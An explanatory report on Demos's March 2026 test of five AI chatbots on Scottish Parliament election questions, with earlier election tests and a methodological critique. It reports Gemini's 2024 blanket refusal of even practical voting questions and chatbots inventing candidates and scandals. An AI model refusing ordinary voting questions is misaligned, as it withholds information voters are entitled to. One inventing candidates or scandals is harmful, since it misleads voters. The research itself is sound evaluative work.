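# The Demos test of AI chatbots before the 2026 Scottish Parliament election

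## Background: the Scottish election of May 2026 and how chatbots answer questions about it

On 27 March 2026, about six weeks before Scotland voted, the London think tank Demos asked five free AI services about 75 questions on three Scottish Parliament constituencies. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*, 34.1% of all their responses contained factual errors.

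Many questions a voter might ask about an election have a definite answer in law or in an official timetable. Several of those answers are different for Scottish Parliament elections than for UK Parliament elections, and some of them were new in 2026.

### The election of 7 May 2026

The Scottish Parliament makes laws for Scotland on matters such as health, education and housing. It has 129 members, or MSPs. Each voter receives two ballot papers, according to *Your guide to voting in the Scottish Parliament election*, a booklet from the Electoral Commission, the independent body that oversees elections in the UK. The voter marks a cross beside a candidate for the local constituency on one paper, and beside a party or independent candidate for the wider region on the other. Each of the 73 constituencies elects one MSP and each of the eight regions elects seven, so everyone in Scotland has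 eight MSPs.

This is the additional member system. The candidate with the most votes wins the constituency. Officials then share out the regional seats using a formula that should bring each party's total in the region close to its share of the vote, according to the Scottish Parliament's *How MSPs are elected*. The formula is a version of the d'Hondt method. Officials divide each party's regional votes by one more than the number of seats it already holds in the region, including constituencies, and give the next seat to the party with the highest result. They repeat this until all seven regional seats are filled. A party with 90,000 regional votes and eight constituencies starts on 10,000 (90,000 divided by 9), while a party with 40,000 votes and no constituencies starts on 40,000.

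The formula only partly offset the constituency results. The Scottish National Party (SNP) won 57 constituencies and one regional seat, while Reform UK won no constituencies and 17 regional seats, according to *Election 2026*, a report for the Parliament's research service by Aiton, Feeney-Seale and colleagues (2026). The SNP still finished with 45% of the chamber on 27.2% of the regional vote, because a region's seven regional seats cannot offset a near sweep of its constituencies. Turnout was 53.2%, or about 2.3 million people. Very few votes could decide a constituency, as in Banffshire and Buchan Coast, where the SNP finished 364 votes ahead of Reform UK.

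The electoral map had changed since the 2021 election. Waldmann (2025), in *Boundary review*, counted 42 constituencies with new boundaries, three with only a new name and 28 unchanged. Among the regions, only Mid Scotland and Fife kept its old boundaries. The order that introduced the new map was approved in October 2025, according to Boundaries Scotland's *New Scottish Parliament constituency and region boundaries agreed* (2025), and the map was first used on 7 May. A voter who had not moved since 2021 could therefore be in a different constituency, and the Electoral Commission advised people to check by postcode.

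The list of sitting MSPs was also not much of a guide to who would be on the ballot paper. Aiton and colleagues listed 42 members who stood down before the election, close to a third of the chamber, including the former First Ministers Nicola Sturgeon and Humza Yousaf. Official candidate lists came late in the process. The dates below come mainly from the Electoral Management Board for Scotland's *Timetable for the Scottish Parliamentary election on Thursday 7 May 2026*. The start of the campaign period comes from SPICe (2026), the Parliament's research service, and the expected dissolution date comes from Aitken's *Dissolution of the Scottish Parliament*.

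| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 to 25 March | Window for the official notice of election |
| 26 March | Start of the campaign period |
| 27 March | Demos test |
| 1 April, 4pm | Close of nominations |
| 1 April, 5pm, to 2 April, 4pm | Publication of the official candidate lists |
| 9 April | Expected dissolution of the Parliament |
| 20 April, midnight | Last moment to register to vote |
| 21 April, 5pm | Last moment to apply for a postal vote |
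| 28 April, 5pm | Last moment to apply for an ordinary proxy vote |
| 7 May, 7am to 10pm | Polling |

Nominations were still open on the day of the test. Parties had announced many of their candidates, but there was no final official list yet to consult for questions about who was standing.

Official sources also disagreed on the registration deadline. The Electoral Commission set it at midnight on 20 April, which matches the Electoral Management Board's timetable. But a warning at the top of *Scottish Parliament elections*, a page on the Scottish Government's public information site mygov.scot, put it at 5pm that day. A chatbot that relied on that warning would have given a deadline seven hours too early.

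### Who could vote, and with what papers

Anyone aged 16 or over on polling day could vote if they were registered in Scotland and met the citizenship rules. UK, Irish and qualifying Commonwealth citizens were eligible, as were other foreign nationals, including EU citizens, who had permission to be in the UK or did not need it. British citizens living overseas and people serving a prison sentence of more than 12 months could not vote, but remand prisoners on the register could, according to Tayside Valuation Joint Board's *Scottish Parliament elections 7 May 2026*.

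The minimum voting age for House of Commons elections was higher, at 18. The UK government's bill would lower it to 16, and opponents tabled amendments to the House of Lords' *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) to keep it at 18. A chatbot that told a Scottish teenager in spring 2026 that the voting age was 18 would therefore have been right about the House of Commons but wrong about the Scottish Parliament.

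Photo ID rules also differ between the two kinds of election. Voters need no ID at a polling station for Scottish Parliament or Scottish council elections, but must show photo ID when they vote in person for the UK Parliament, according to mygov.scot's *How to vote*. Renfrewshire Council's *Voter ID* (2026), issued a month before the Demos test, gives the same rule. England also held local elections on 7 May, and voters there had to bring ID, according to the Electoral Commission's *Post poll statement* (2026). UK-wide advice to "bring your ID" was therefore correct for voters in England but wrong for those in Scotland.

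In a letter on the Caithness Business website, the Scottish Government had expressed concern that people who wrongly expected an ID check in May 2026 might be put off voting. The letter cites an Electoral Commission finding that the ID rule stopped 0.08% of those who tried to vote at a polling station in the UK general election of July 2024. That figure leaves out everyone who stayed at home because they had no ID or were unsure whether theirs would be accepted, which is the group a false answer about ID would harm.

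### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot answers typed questions in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of text. During training, the model processes the text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many adjustments, the model can continue almost any text fluently. Developers then train it further on example conversations and ratings of its replies, so that it responds to a question instead of merely extending it.

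When a voter types a question *q*, the model computes probabilities for the first token of a reply, the software picks one, and the process runs again with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole reply of *n* tokens is the product of the steps:

P(reply | *q*) = P(*t*₁ | *q*) × P(*t*₂ | *q*, *t*₁) × … × P(*tₙ* | *q*, *t*₁, …, *tₙ*₋₁)

None of these terms measures whether the reply is true. Likely replies are often true because much of the training text is accurate, but the link is indirect. The software also usually picks tokens with some randomness, so two people who ask the same question in the same minute may get different answers.

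A model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff, commonly months before the public can use the model. A chatbot may then run on that model for many more months. Training text that ended in June 2025, for example, could include Boundaries Scotland's draft proposals and plenty of material on the old constituencies, but not the October 2025 order that made the new map law.

A web search can fill that gap. The chatbot turns the question into a search query, fetches some pages and adds text from them to the model's input. The model then writes a reply using both this text and what it learned in training. Many chatbots search only for some questions, and people do not always notice whether a search has taken place. The reply can still be wrong after a search, because the page may be old or about a different election, or the model may misreport a good page.

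A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact without a source. An invented candidate would be a hallucination, since no page lists that person. A reply that places a voter in a constituency from the 2021 map is outdated, because it was once correct and many pages still include it. People often casually call both errors hallucinations. Giving the model newer pages may fix an outdated answer, but a model can invent facts even when it has good pages to draw on. An error rate, meaning the share of responses with at least one factual error, doesn't distinguish between the two.

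### The five services

Demos tested ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and Replika, according to a summary of its *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT is OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, and Gemini is Google's. In 2024, 58% of people in the UK had heard of ChatGPT and 15% had heard of Gemini, according to survey figures in the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It is available inside the social network X and can draw on posts there.

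AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google places above some search results. They differ from chatbots mostly in how people come across them. Someone who opens ChatGPT has chosen to ask an AI system, but someone who types "Scottish election voter ID" into Google may just want a link and get an AI-written answer as well. Google decides when a summary appears. The summary draws on pages from the search, so it is more likely to be current than a reply based only on training text, and the reader can compare it with the results underneath.

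Replika is a companion chatbot whose users create a character with a name and a personality and talk to it over weeks or months, often about themselves. Few people would go to it first for a polling date, but a conversation can turn to politics, and a user who has come to trust the character may not check its answer.

The 34.1% error rate pools responses from two Google products, two rival general chatbots and a companion app, so it is not the rate for ChatGPT or any other single service. Local Government Lawyer noted that reliability varied significantly between services.

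### Demos and "epistemic security"

Demos is a non-profit think tank that does research and campaigns for policy changes. The chatbot test is part of its programme on epistemic security. Elizabeth Seger, who co-leads Demos's digital policy work, defined this in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026) as a society's collective ability to produce and exchange trustworthy information. In this approach, information is like food or energy in that it reaches people through a supply chain. It passes from journalists, researchers and public bodies through platforms to the reader, and a fault at any point can do harm at the end. On this view, a chatbot that answers voters' questions is a new link in the chain.

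Much of the programme concerns emergencies. In September 2025 Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, brought together 30 experts to work through four imagined crises, including a bank run set off by false reports and deepfakes. In *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, Seger (2026) used the exercise to identify seven areas for government action. They include reviving local news, teaching media literacy, managing AI risks and setting crisis protocols for online platforms. Seger added that the work would often need new policy and regulation. An election is less severe than a bank run but is vulnerable in a similar way, because people must act by a fixed date on whatever they have been able to find out.

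Before it tested the chatbots, Demos already held that the UK's information supply was fragile and that government should do more to protect it. *Electoral Hallucinations* recommends that the government close what Demos calls a regulatory gap, and a high error rate strengthens the case for doing so. This is not evidence that Demos miscounted, and anyone can check an answer about polling day or photo ID against an official page. Demos's position matters more for judgement calls, such as which questions to ask, which services to include, and how serious a mistake must be to count as an error.

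## 2023 to 2025: what earlier tests of chatbots on elections had found

Researchers had been putting voters' questions to chatbots since at least August 2023, more than two years before Demos did so for Scotland. Their results are now dated, as the models they tested are several generations old and newer tests, such as States United's *AI and Elections*, have found better accuracy. But the early work shaped what people expected before 2026, and the researchers had to settle questions that still affect any error rate, such as who should mark the answers and whether a refusal counts as a failure.

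### The first tests, 2023 and early 2024

Two European non-profits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, began by testing Bing Chat (later renamed Copilot), the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, which combined OpenAI's GPT-4 model with web search. Their *Generative AI and elections* (2023) covers three elections held in October 2023: the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Hesse and Bavaria.

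The two groups held a workshop with academics and journalists to work out what voters were likely to type. They wrote 3,515 prompts in several languages but managed to run only 867, because Microsoft's checks against automated use kept interrupting the work. They ran many of these repeatedly between 21 August and 2 October and collected 5,759 answers. Thirteen coders from the two organisations then marked 1,374 of the answers. Each answer had one coder, who consulted a second if unsure.

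Any answer with a factual error counted as an error. Error-free answers that dodged the question or carried a disclaimer counted as evasive, and the rest counted as accurate. Of Bing Chat's answers, 420 (31%) had errors, 538 (39%) were evasive and 416 (30%) were accurate. Without the evasive group, errors make up half of the remaining 836 answers. That slightly overstates Bing Chat's error rate, because some of the evasive answers were correct but carried a disclaimer.

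Bing Chat often got candidates wrong. The researchers asked it 13 times who the parties' top candidates in Hesse were, and it answered correctly three times. It often named Volker Bouffier for the conservative CDU, although he had retired from politics more than a year earlier. When asked another question about who was running in Hesse, it gave outdated names on 21 August, the right ones on 24 August and different outdated names a week later. Accuracy hardly improved as the elections came closer, so AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics ruled out a shortage of information as the cause of the errors. Accuracy also varied widely by language, with 52% of the English answers accurate, compared with 28% of the German and 19% of the French.

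The groups sent Microsoft some of the prompts that had produced wrong answers, and the company replied that it had corrected some of the answers. In a small retest, Bing Chat reported opinion polls more accurately and no longer recommended extremist Telegram channels. It still invented a scandal in two of three answers about allegations against politicians, so Microsoft seemed to have corrected particular answers without fixing the cause of the errors.

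*Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) describes a workshop held in the United States in January 2024 by the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. More than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to five models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. They voted in small teams on each of the 130 answers, and counted an answer as inaccurate if more than half the team thought it was.

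By that rule, 51% of the answers were inaccurate. The figure rises to 63% if an answer counts as inaccurate when even one expert rated it so. Majorities also rated 40% of the answers harmful, for instance because they might discourage someone from voting. GPT-4 did best, with about one in five answers inaccurate, compared with nearly half for Claude and more than 60% for the other three models.

One of the errors could easily have kept someone from voting. When asked "How do I register to vote in Nevada?", four of the five models gave a registration deadline weeks before the election, but Nevada has let people register on election day since 2019. Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's Secretary of State and one of the testers, said that anyone who relied on the chatbot close to the election "would have never voted".

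Meta called the analysis "meaningless". The testers had reached the models through APIs, the connections software developers use, and Meta said its public chatbot mostly sent people to state election authorities when the company tried the same prompts. This is a fair reason not to treat 51% as the error rate of the chatbots voters used. It is a weaker defence of the models, because other companies build apps on those APIs, and a voter may not know which model an app runs on.

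### The European and UK elections of 2024

Several smaller tests covered the European Parliament election of June 2024. Correctiv's *Don't bother asking AI about the EU elections* (2024) includes a chatbot's answer in Russian that wrongly named Olaf Scholz and four other well-known German politicians as their parties' lead candidates. As in Hesse, the chatbot gave famous names instead of the correct ones.

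Researchers at the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, put six questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service, in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They checked the answers themselves and stressed that the research was not systematic, so *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* (2024) gives examples but no error rate. In French and Spanish, ChatGPT gave the correct number of seats in the new European Parliament, 720. In German and Italian it gave 705, the size of the outgoing Parliament, apparently without searching the web. Perplexity wrongly said in Italian that people could vote for more than one party by writing percentages on the ballot paper, which would have made their vote invalid.

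For the UK general election of 4 July 2024, three researchers at the Reuters Institute tested chatbots on 100 questions with verifiable answers. They took every suitable question from the election guides of BBC News, the *Daily Telegraph* and several public bodies, including the Electoral Commission, added all the election claims that the fact-checkers Full Fact and PA Media had examined, and removed duplicates. Forty-five questions were about procedure, such as the date of the election, and seven were about party policy. The other 48 asked whether a claim was true, for example that Labour planned a £2,000 tax rise on every working family.

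Between 24 June and 3 July the researchers put each question to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Perplexity in their default settings, collecting 300 responses. The lead researcher and his two colleagues first marked a sample separately and settled their differences, and then he marked all 300. They counted a response as correct if its main answer was right, even if it contained a small mistake elsewhere. Counting every factual error would have produced worse results. This is one reason the UK figures are not directly comparable with the Demos figure, which is 34.1% of all responses from the five services combined.

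| Result for 100 questions | ChatGPT-4o | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78% | 83% |
| Partly correct | 13% | 4% |
| Wrong | 8% | 13% |
| No answer | 1% | 0% |

The five-point gap in correct answers is too small to rank the two services, and the researchers treated them as about equal. Perplexity was more often plainly wrong, while ChatGPT was more often partly right. The wrong answers did not differ in tone from the correct ones.

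Gemini answered only ten of the 100 questions. Two of those answers were wrong and one was partly correct. For the other 90, it returned one of three stock messages that pointed to Google Search. Two wrong answers to 100 questions would be the lowest error rate of the three services, but that rate is almost useless as a measure of Gemini's accuracy, because a service can avoid errors by not answering.

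ChatGPT linked to sources in 70 responses and Perplexity in 99. News sites made up a little over a third of the links from each, and official sites about a fifth. Links to fact-checkers were 17% of ChatGPT's total but only 5% of Perplexity's. The rest went to parties, think tanks, universities and a mixed group that included Wikipedia. Perplexity linked most often to BBC News, and ChatGPT to Full Fact.

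Those links are also a reason to be somewhat cautious about the good results. Nearly half of the questions came from fact-checkers who had already published the answers, so a chatbot with web search could look them up. Fact-checkers have not covered many of the things voters wonder about. The Reuters Institute warned that its questions might not be representative of what the public had asked.

Two of the mistakes matter for Scotland. ChatGPT named Humza Yousaf as leader of the SNP, although he had resigned and John Swinney had replaced him in May. The researchers marked the whole response wrong, but acknowledged that a more lenient marker might have called it partly correct because the three other leaders it listed were right. When they asked Perplexity who was standing in Blaenau Gwent and Rhymney, a newly drawn Welsh constituency, it got only the Labour candidate's name right. One of the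 others it named had stood in the old Blaenau Gwent seat in 2019, but for a different party from the one Perplexity gave. The remaining names seem to have been hallucinations.

### How companies blocked election questions, and what was left of the blocks by 2026

Gemini did not answer election questions in 2024 because of company policy. Google had announced in December 2023 that it would restrict answers about elections, and in March 2024 it confirmed to TechCrunch that it was extending the restrictions worldwide. The filter also blocked practical questions. When Tech Monitor asked "how do I register to vote in the UK", it got the same stock reply as when it asked whether Joe Biden should win a second term. In May 2024, Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that works on elections, asked Gemini practical voting questions in ten languages for its paper *When Misinformation Becomes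 Disinformation* and got no answers. Google later also applied restrictions to AI Overviews.

Other companies preferred to send people to other websites for voting information. OpenAI promised in January 2024 to direct Americans to CanIVote.org, though Angwin and colleagues found no mention of it in any GPT-4 answer they collected. Anthropic began a US trial of a pop-up linking to TurboVote, another voting site. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* (2024) shows one answer in which ChatGPT displayed a prominent notice sending voters to the Electoral Commission's website.

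The blocks reduced the number of wrong answers but did little to improve the answers that got through. AlgorithmWatch and the research company CASM Technology tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot on German state elections in August 2024. *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* (Marsh, 2024) reported some improvement since 2023 but concluded that the chatbots were still an unsuitable source of political information. In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, AlgorithmWatch credited its own research with making Copilot's German-language safeguards more reliable. The next test, Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, covered the German federal election of 2025 and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

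Google kept its restrictions for a long time, and Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025) still listed politics among the forbidden topics that March. By September 2026, however, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as opening up to questions about the US midterm elections. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) said that Google was adding election tools to AI Overviews, the Gemini app and AI Mode, its conversational form of search. Some of the information comes from Democracy Works, a US non-profit that gathers polling places and similar details from election officials. Its *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) said that the information would reach the Gemini app "soon". An October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced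 that OpenAI had built the same organisation's data into ChatGPT.

Giving a chatbot official data is better than having it not answer, at least for questions the data cover. But these arrangements were for American voters, and the companies announced them months after Scotland had voted.

Some blocking also remained, and whether a voter got an answer still depended on the product and the country. In late October 2026, Google's AI Mode told American users who had won the 2016 presidential election but referred them to official results for 2020. Google blamed a "technology gap", according to *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026). *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) reported a test of both products in which the Gemini app named Biden without difficulty. AI Mode also named Biden for a journalist in the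 UK, until she made her connection appear to come from the United States, according to *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026).

### Local candidates and devolved elections

None of these tests covered a devolved election in the UK, meaning one for the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd or the Northern Ireland Assembly. The nearest precedents were the 2023 tests in German states and Swiss cantons. When asked about a particular canton's candidates, Bing Chat answered correctly in only a few cases, and sometimes said the candidates were not yet known when they were.

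The UK evidence on local candidates came from a few questions about Westminster constituencies, too few to show which results were typical. Perplexity failed in Blaenau Gwent and Rhymney, but when the Reuters Institute asked about Alyn and Deeside, another Welsh seat, both Perplexity and ChatGPT listed the right candidates. The researchers had also asked in the last two weeks before polling day, when the official candidate lists were final. Questions asked earlier in a campaign, as Demos's were, are harder to answer. The researchers had put each question to each service only once, although the Hesse results had shown how much the answers could change from one day to the next.

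The AlgorithmWatch, Proof News and Reuters Institute tests did not include Grok, AI Overviews or Replika, three of the five services that Demos chose. The Reuters Institute did note that in the summer of 2024 Grok produced false information that Kamala Harris could not appear on the presidential ballot, which reached millions of people.

The UK tests also could not show whether a chatbot would apply the rules of the right election. In its answer about Alyn and Deeside, ChatGPT correctly added that voters would need photo ID, but the same advice would have been wrong for a Scottish Parliament constituency.

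## 27 March 2026: how Demos ran the test

Demos ran the whole test on Friday, 27 March 2026. Robinson, in *A Scottish Post*, a newsletter article based on the Demos report, says the researchers put 75 questions about three real Scottish constituencies to each of the five services. They used the free versions. Robinson's account is alarmed in tone, but its main figure, errors in 34.1% of responses across all the services, matches the one Local Government Lawyer took from the report. *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) describes the results for ChatGPT and Replika in similar terms.

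### The constituencies and the questions

Robinson does not name the three constituencies or explain why Demos picked them. The choice could matter a good deal, because questions about some constituencies are much harder to answer. In 28 of the 73, voters had only five candidates, one from each party that stood in every constituency, while Edinburgh Central had 11, according to *SP26* (2026), Ballot Box Scotland's count of every official candidate list. Three newly redrawn seats with long ballot papers would be a tougher test than three unchanged seats with short ones, and no three seats can represent all 73.

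Robinson paraphrases five of the questions: who is running in a constituency, what scandals surround a candidate, when election day is, what a voter needs in order to vote, and what is happening with the investigation into the SNP. Lepper's examples include a wrong answer about a candidate's position on the Scottish Assisted Dying Bill, so the researchers evidently also asked about policy.

Some of these are far easier to mark than others. An official page states whether voters need ID. The election date was also certain by then, because councils had already published the formal notice of the election. East Lothian Council's *Public notices* (2026) dates its notice 16 March. A candidate's position on assisted dying can be harder to check. A sitting MSP has a voting record, but a first-time candidate may have said one thing at a public meeting and something vaguer in a leaflet.

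Robinson's paraphrase of the scandal question implies that there is a scandal to describe, and a chatbot may well invent one in response. Demos's own wording may have been more neutral. A voter who has heard a rumour could easily ask the question as Robinson words it, and a good answer would be that there is no record of any scandal. But a test with many such questions would produce more invented scandals than one with few, and Robinson does not give the number of questions of each type.

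### How the researchers marked the responses

Robinson reports that, across all the services, 55.6% of responses were "entirely accurate", 25.3% were partly accurate but contained errors, and 8.75% were "entirely inaccurate". The last two categories make up the 34.1% of responses counted as wrong, so about three-quarters of those were partly accurate.

The three categories add up to just under 90%. Robinson does not explain the rest, which seems most likely to be refusals and answers too vague to mark. The blog post *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* gives 44.4% as the share of responses that were at least partly wrong. That counts everything outside the "entirely accurate" category as an error, including the unexplained tenth, so 34.1% is the better figure.

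Neither Robinson nor Lepper explains how serious a mistake had to be before a response lost its "entirely accurate" mark. If any factual slip was enough, the rule was stricter than the one the Reuters Institute used in 2024, when a response with a small mistake could still count as correct. A rule like that also penalises long answers. Suppose a response makes *m* separate factual claims and each has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is then:

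P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

If *p* is 2%, a response with three claims has about a 6% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has about a 33% chance. So an error rate of about a third does not mean that a third of the chatbots' claims were false. A service that writes long replies can also look less reliable than one that writes short replies, even if each claim is just as likely to be correct.

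The number of responses is unclear because the reported figures don't all fit "75 questions to each service". Robinson gives an error rate of 8.97% for Grok, but six errors in 75 responses would be 8% and seven would be 9.3%. Seven errors in 78 responses would be 8.97%, and the rates for ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika also fit 78, which might be 26 questions for each constituency. The combined percentages fit a total of 320 responses, not the 375 or 390 that five full sets would give. If four services gave 78 responses each, that leaves only eight for AI Overviews.

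That would make some sense, because Google does not show a summary for every search, and Robinson gives no separate rate for AI Overviews. But it is only an inference from rounded percentages, and it would mean that five of the eight summaries had errors, a worse rate than Replika's, although Robinson ranks Replika last. Perhaps Demos left such a small group out of the ranking. If the inference is right, the 34.1% is almost entirely a result for four chatbots.

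The accounts by Robinson, Lepper and Local Government Lawyer leave out other parts of the procedure. They do not mention whether web search was on, which matters most for anything that had changed recently, or whether each question began a new conversation. In a continuing conversation the model's input includes its earlier replies, so it could repeat a candidate it had invented, and one mistake would count several times. It is also unclear who marked the responses, or whether a second person checked them. This hardly matters for answers about the election date, but it matters more for deciding between "partly accurate" and "entirely inaccurate", where two careful people could disagree.

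### Judging a list of candidates before nominations closed

Questions about who was standing had no final answer on 27 March, because nominations were still open. Candidates could also withdraw until 4pm on 1 April, according to the Electoral Management Board for Scotland.

Ballot Box Scotland noted that major parties typically announce most of their candidates in advance. Five parties stood in every constituency and accounted for 365 of the 437 constituency candidates. The other 72 were six Greens, the independents and the candidates of small parties, many of them hard to track before the official lists appear. There were also last-minute deselections and withdrawals.

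A correct answer about who was standing could go out of date within days. In Shetland, the last of the eight candidates, the independent Peter Tait, entered on Monday 30 March, according to Shetland News' *Eight candidates confirmed as countdown to Scottish Parliament election begins* (2026). A chatbot that named the other seven on the day of the test, Friday 27 March, could have been right then but one name short by Monday. The Alba Party, founded before the 2021 election, was legally deregistered on 26 March, so a reply that listed it among the parties standing would have been one day out of date.

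A marker could check these answers against what was public on 27 March or against the official lists published the following week. Using what was public that day is fairer to the chatbots, but it requires a careful record of party announcements up to then. Using the official lists is easier and would count Tait's absence as an error. Ideally, a chatbot would have named the declared candidates and added that nominations closed on 1 April, and a marking scheme should credit that warning. Robinson does not say which standard Demos applied.

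This uncertainty affects the Demos results on missing names and people who later dropped out, so the results are least reliable for incomplete candidate lists. It does not affect the results on voting rules, such as voter ID, or on the candidate Replika made up, who was on no party's list before or after nominations closed.

### One day, one run and a chosen set of questions

Demos tested all the services on one day, when the same news and web pages were available to each. A difference between two services therefore cannot come from one having been tested after a party changed its candidate. The Reuters Institute spread its 2024 test over ten days and did not have this safeguard.

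The disadvantage is that 27 March, only a day after the campaign period began, was not a typical day of the campaign. Questions about candidates became easier to answer once the official lists were out, at least for a chatbot that searched the web. Companies also change their models and settings without much notice, and answers can change from one day to the next for no obvious reason, as the title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* suggests. The error rate in the first week of May could have been higher or lower than in March.

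Demos also ran each question only once per service, which makes it hard to tell how often a chatbot would repeat any single answer. A chatbot that invents an expenses scandal in its only run might do so every second time someone asks, or once in 200 times. Running a handful of questions ten times each would have helped distinguish these cases. Single runs are not a serious problem for an average over many questions, since lucky and unlucky runs tend to balance out.

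With 320 responses, an error rate of 34.1% has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way. For a single service with 78 responses and an error rate near one half, the margin is about 11 points, so ChatGPT and Replika might have swapped places on another run. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is too large for chance to explain. These margins assume that the questions were a random sample and that each response was independent of the others, and neither is likely here. If the researchers asked about voter ID once for each constituency, a chatbot with the rule wrong would probably fail all three times, so the true uncertainty is larger.

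A bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what voters experienced is that researchers wrote the questions. An error rate for real use would be a weighted average:

Error rate for voters = Σ *w*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ

Here *e*ᵢ is how often the chatbot gets question *i* wrong, and *w*ᵢ is that question's share of all the questions voters ask about the election. The Demos test gives some idea of the *e* terms but doesn't measure the *w* terms, because it counts every question equally. For example, suppose a chatbot is wrong on 60% of questions about scandals and 10% of questions about voting rules. A test with equal numbers of each would find an error rate of 35%. If voters ask nine questions about rules for every one about scandals, they will get wrong answers 15% of the time.

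Demos describes its results as new evidence of the "scale" of these services' unreliability during elections. The test's design cannot support that claim about the scale of the problem among voters. It can show that free services gave false answers to questions an ordinary voter could plausibly ask, since one clear case is enough to show that an error is possible. This is useful even without a reliable error rate, because companies and election officials can act on an error once someone has documented it.

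The published examples add to the difficulty because Robinson and Lepper naturally concentrate on the most striking mistakes. By contrast, when the Reuters Institute published its first findings on the 2024 election, it drew six questions at random from a set of 79, so readers saw dull correct answers along with the wrong ones. The invented scandals are good evidence that the services can go badly wrong, but they do not show what an average response looked like.

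### The replies from OpenAI and Replika's maker

OpenAI objected that Demos's approach was not typical of how people use ChatGPT, that the version tested seemed out of date, and that users can tell ChatGPT to search the web.

The complaint about typical use has some merit. Nobody asks a chatbot 75 questions about three constituencies, and real users often follow up a doubtful answer or mention where they live. But a voter sees one response at a time, and few election questions are more ordinary than when polling day is. The mix of questions may be untypical, and OpenAI can check that much better than Demos because it can study how people actually use ChatGPT. Its objection would be stronger with figures on what people ask about elections and how often the answers are right.

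When Full Fact tested models through an API, OpenAI objected that this was not the typical consumer ChatGPT experience. That objection, like Meta's similar complaint about the Proof News test, applies less to Demos, which tested the free service itself.

OpenAI's objection about the model version could mean two things. If OpenAI meant that it had replaced the model by the time Demos published in May, the March answers are still what the service was giving out in March, and only a new test could show whether the newer model was better. If it meant that the model was already old on 27 March, the objection would count against Demos only if the researchers had reached that model in a way that ordinary users rarely do. Free users mostly get whichever model the company assigns them. If ChatGPT gave Demos an old model by default, other free users could have got it too, and OpenAI would be admitting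 a problem with its free service. A record of the model and settings used for each response would show which explanation is right.

Telling ChatGPT to search would probably have prevented some of the errors, especially those about recent events, but that is a weak defence of the answers people get by default. People have to suspect that an answer may be out of date before they ask for a search, and a confident reply about voter ID gives them no reason to. Those most likely to ask already know that chatbots can be wrong about elections. OpenAI could instead make ChatGPT search whenever a question concerns an election, which would help people who have never heard of a training cutoff, though some errors would remain.

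Replika is made by Luka, Inc., according to JCOTS's *Snapshot* (2025), a briefing on chatbots for legislators in the US state of Virginia. The company replied that Replika is not meant for facts, which is a reasonable objection to treating it as a rival to Gemini or ChatGPT. Replika's errors probably also reach fewer voters than the same errors from ChatGPT would.

It is a poorer reason to leave Replika out altogether. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) argues that a chatbot's risks come from its underlying language model and its design, whichever category the company sells it under. That argument concerns companionship and emotional harm, but part of it also applies to elections. When the researchers asked about candidates, Replika answered, and some of its answers included people and scandals that did not exist. If the product is not meant for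 facts, the obvious safeguard is for it to decline such questions and refer the user to the Electoral Commission.

The objection matters for the combined figure because Replika had the highest error rate of the services Robinson lists, at 56.4%. If all five services contributed equally, the error rate without Replika would be about 28.5% instead of 34.1%. If AI Overviews supplied only eight responses, the rate without Replika would be about 27%.

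## What the chatbots got wrong

The share of responses containing an error varied widely between services. *A Scottish Post*, written by Tim Chambers for Will Robinson's newsletter, gives 56.4% for Replika, 46.2% for ChatGPT, 21.8% for Gemini and 8.97% for Grok.

The combined error rate for all five services was 34.1%, which falls in the gap between the rates for Gemini and ChatGPT and represents neither well. Demos calls all five services "popular", but the combined rate isn't weighted by how many people use each one. A Replika response counts as much as a ChatGPT response, though ChatGPT probably answers many more voters.

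| Service | Error rate | Errors (inferred) | Responses (inferred) | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 56.4% | 44 | 78 | 45 to 67% |
| ChatGPT | 46.2% | 36 | 78 | 36 to 57% |
| Gemini | 21.8% | 17 | 78 | 14 to 32% |
| Grok | 8.97% | 7 | 78 | 4 to 17% |
| AI Overviews | not given | 5 | 8 | 31 to 86% |
| All five together | 34.1% | 109 | 320 | 29 to 39% |

The error rates in this table are published figures, and the other columns are calculated from them. "Errors" means responses with at least one error. If the counts are right, Replika and ChatGPT produced 80 of the 109 such responses, or nearly three-quarters.

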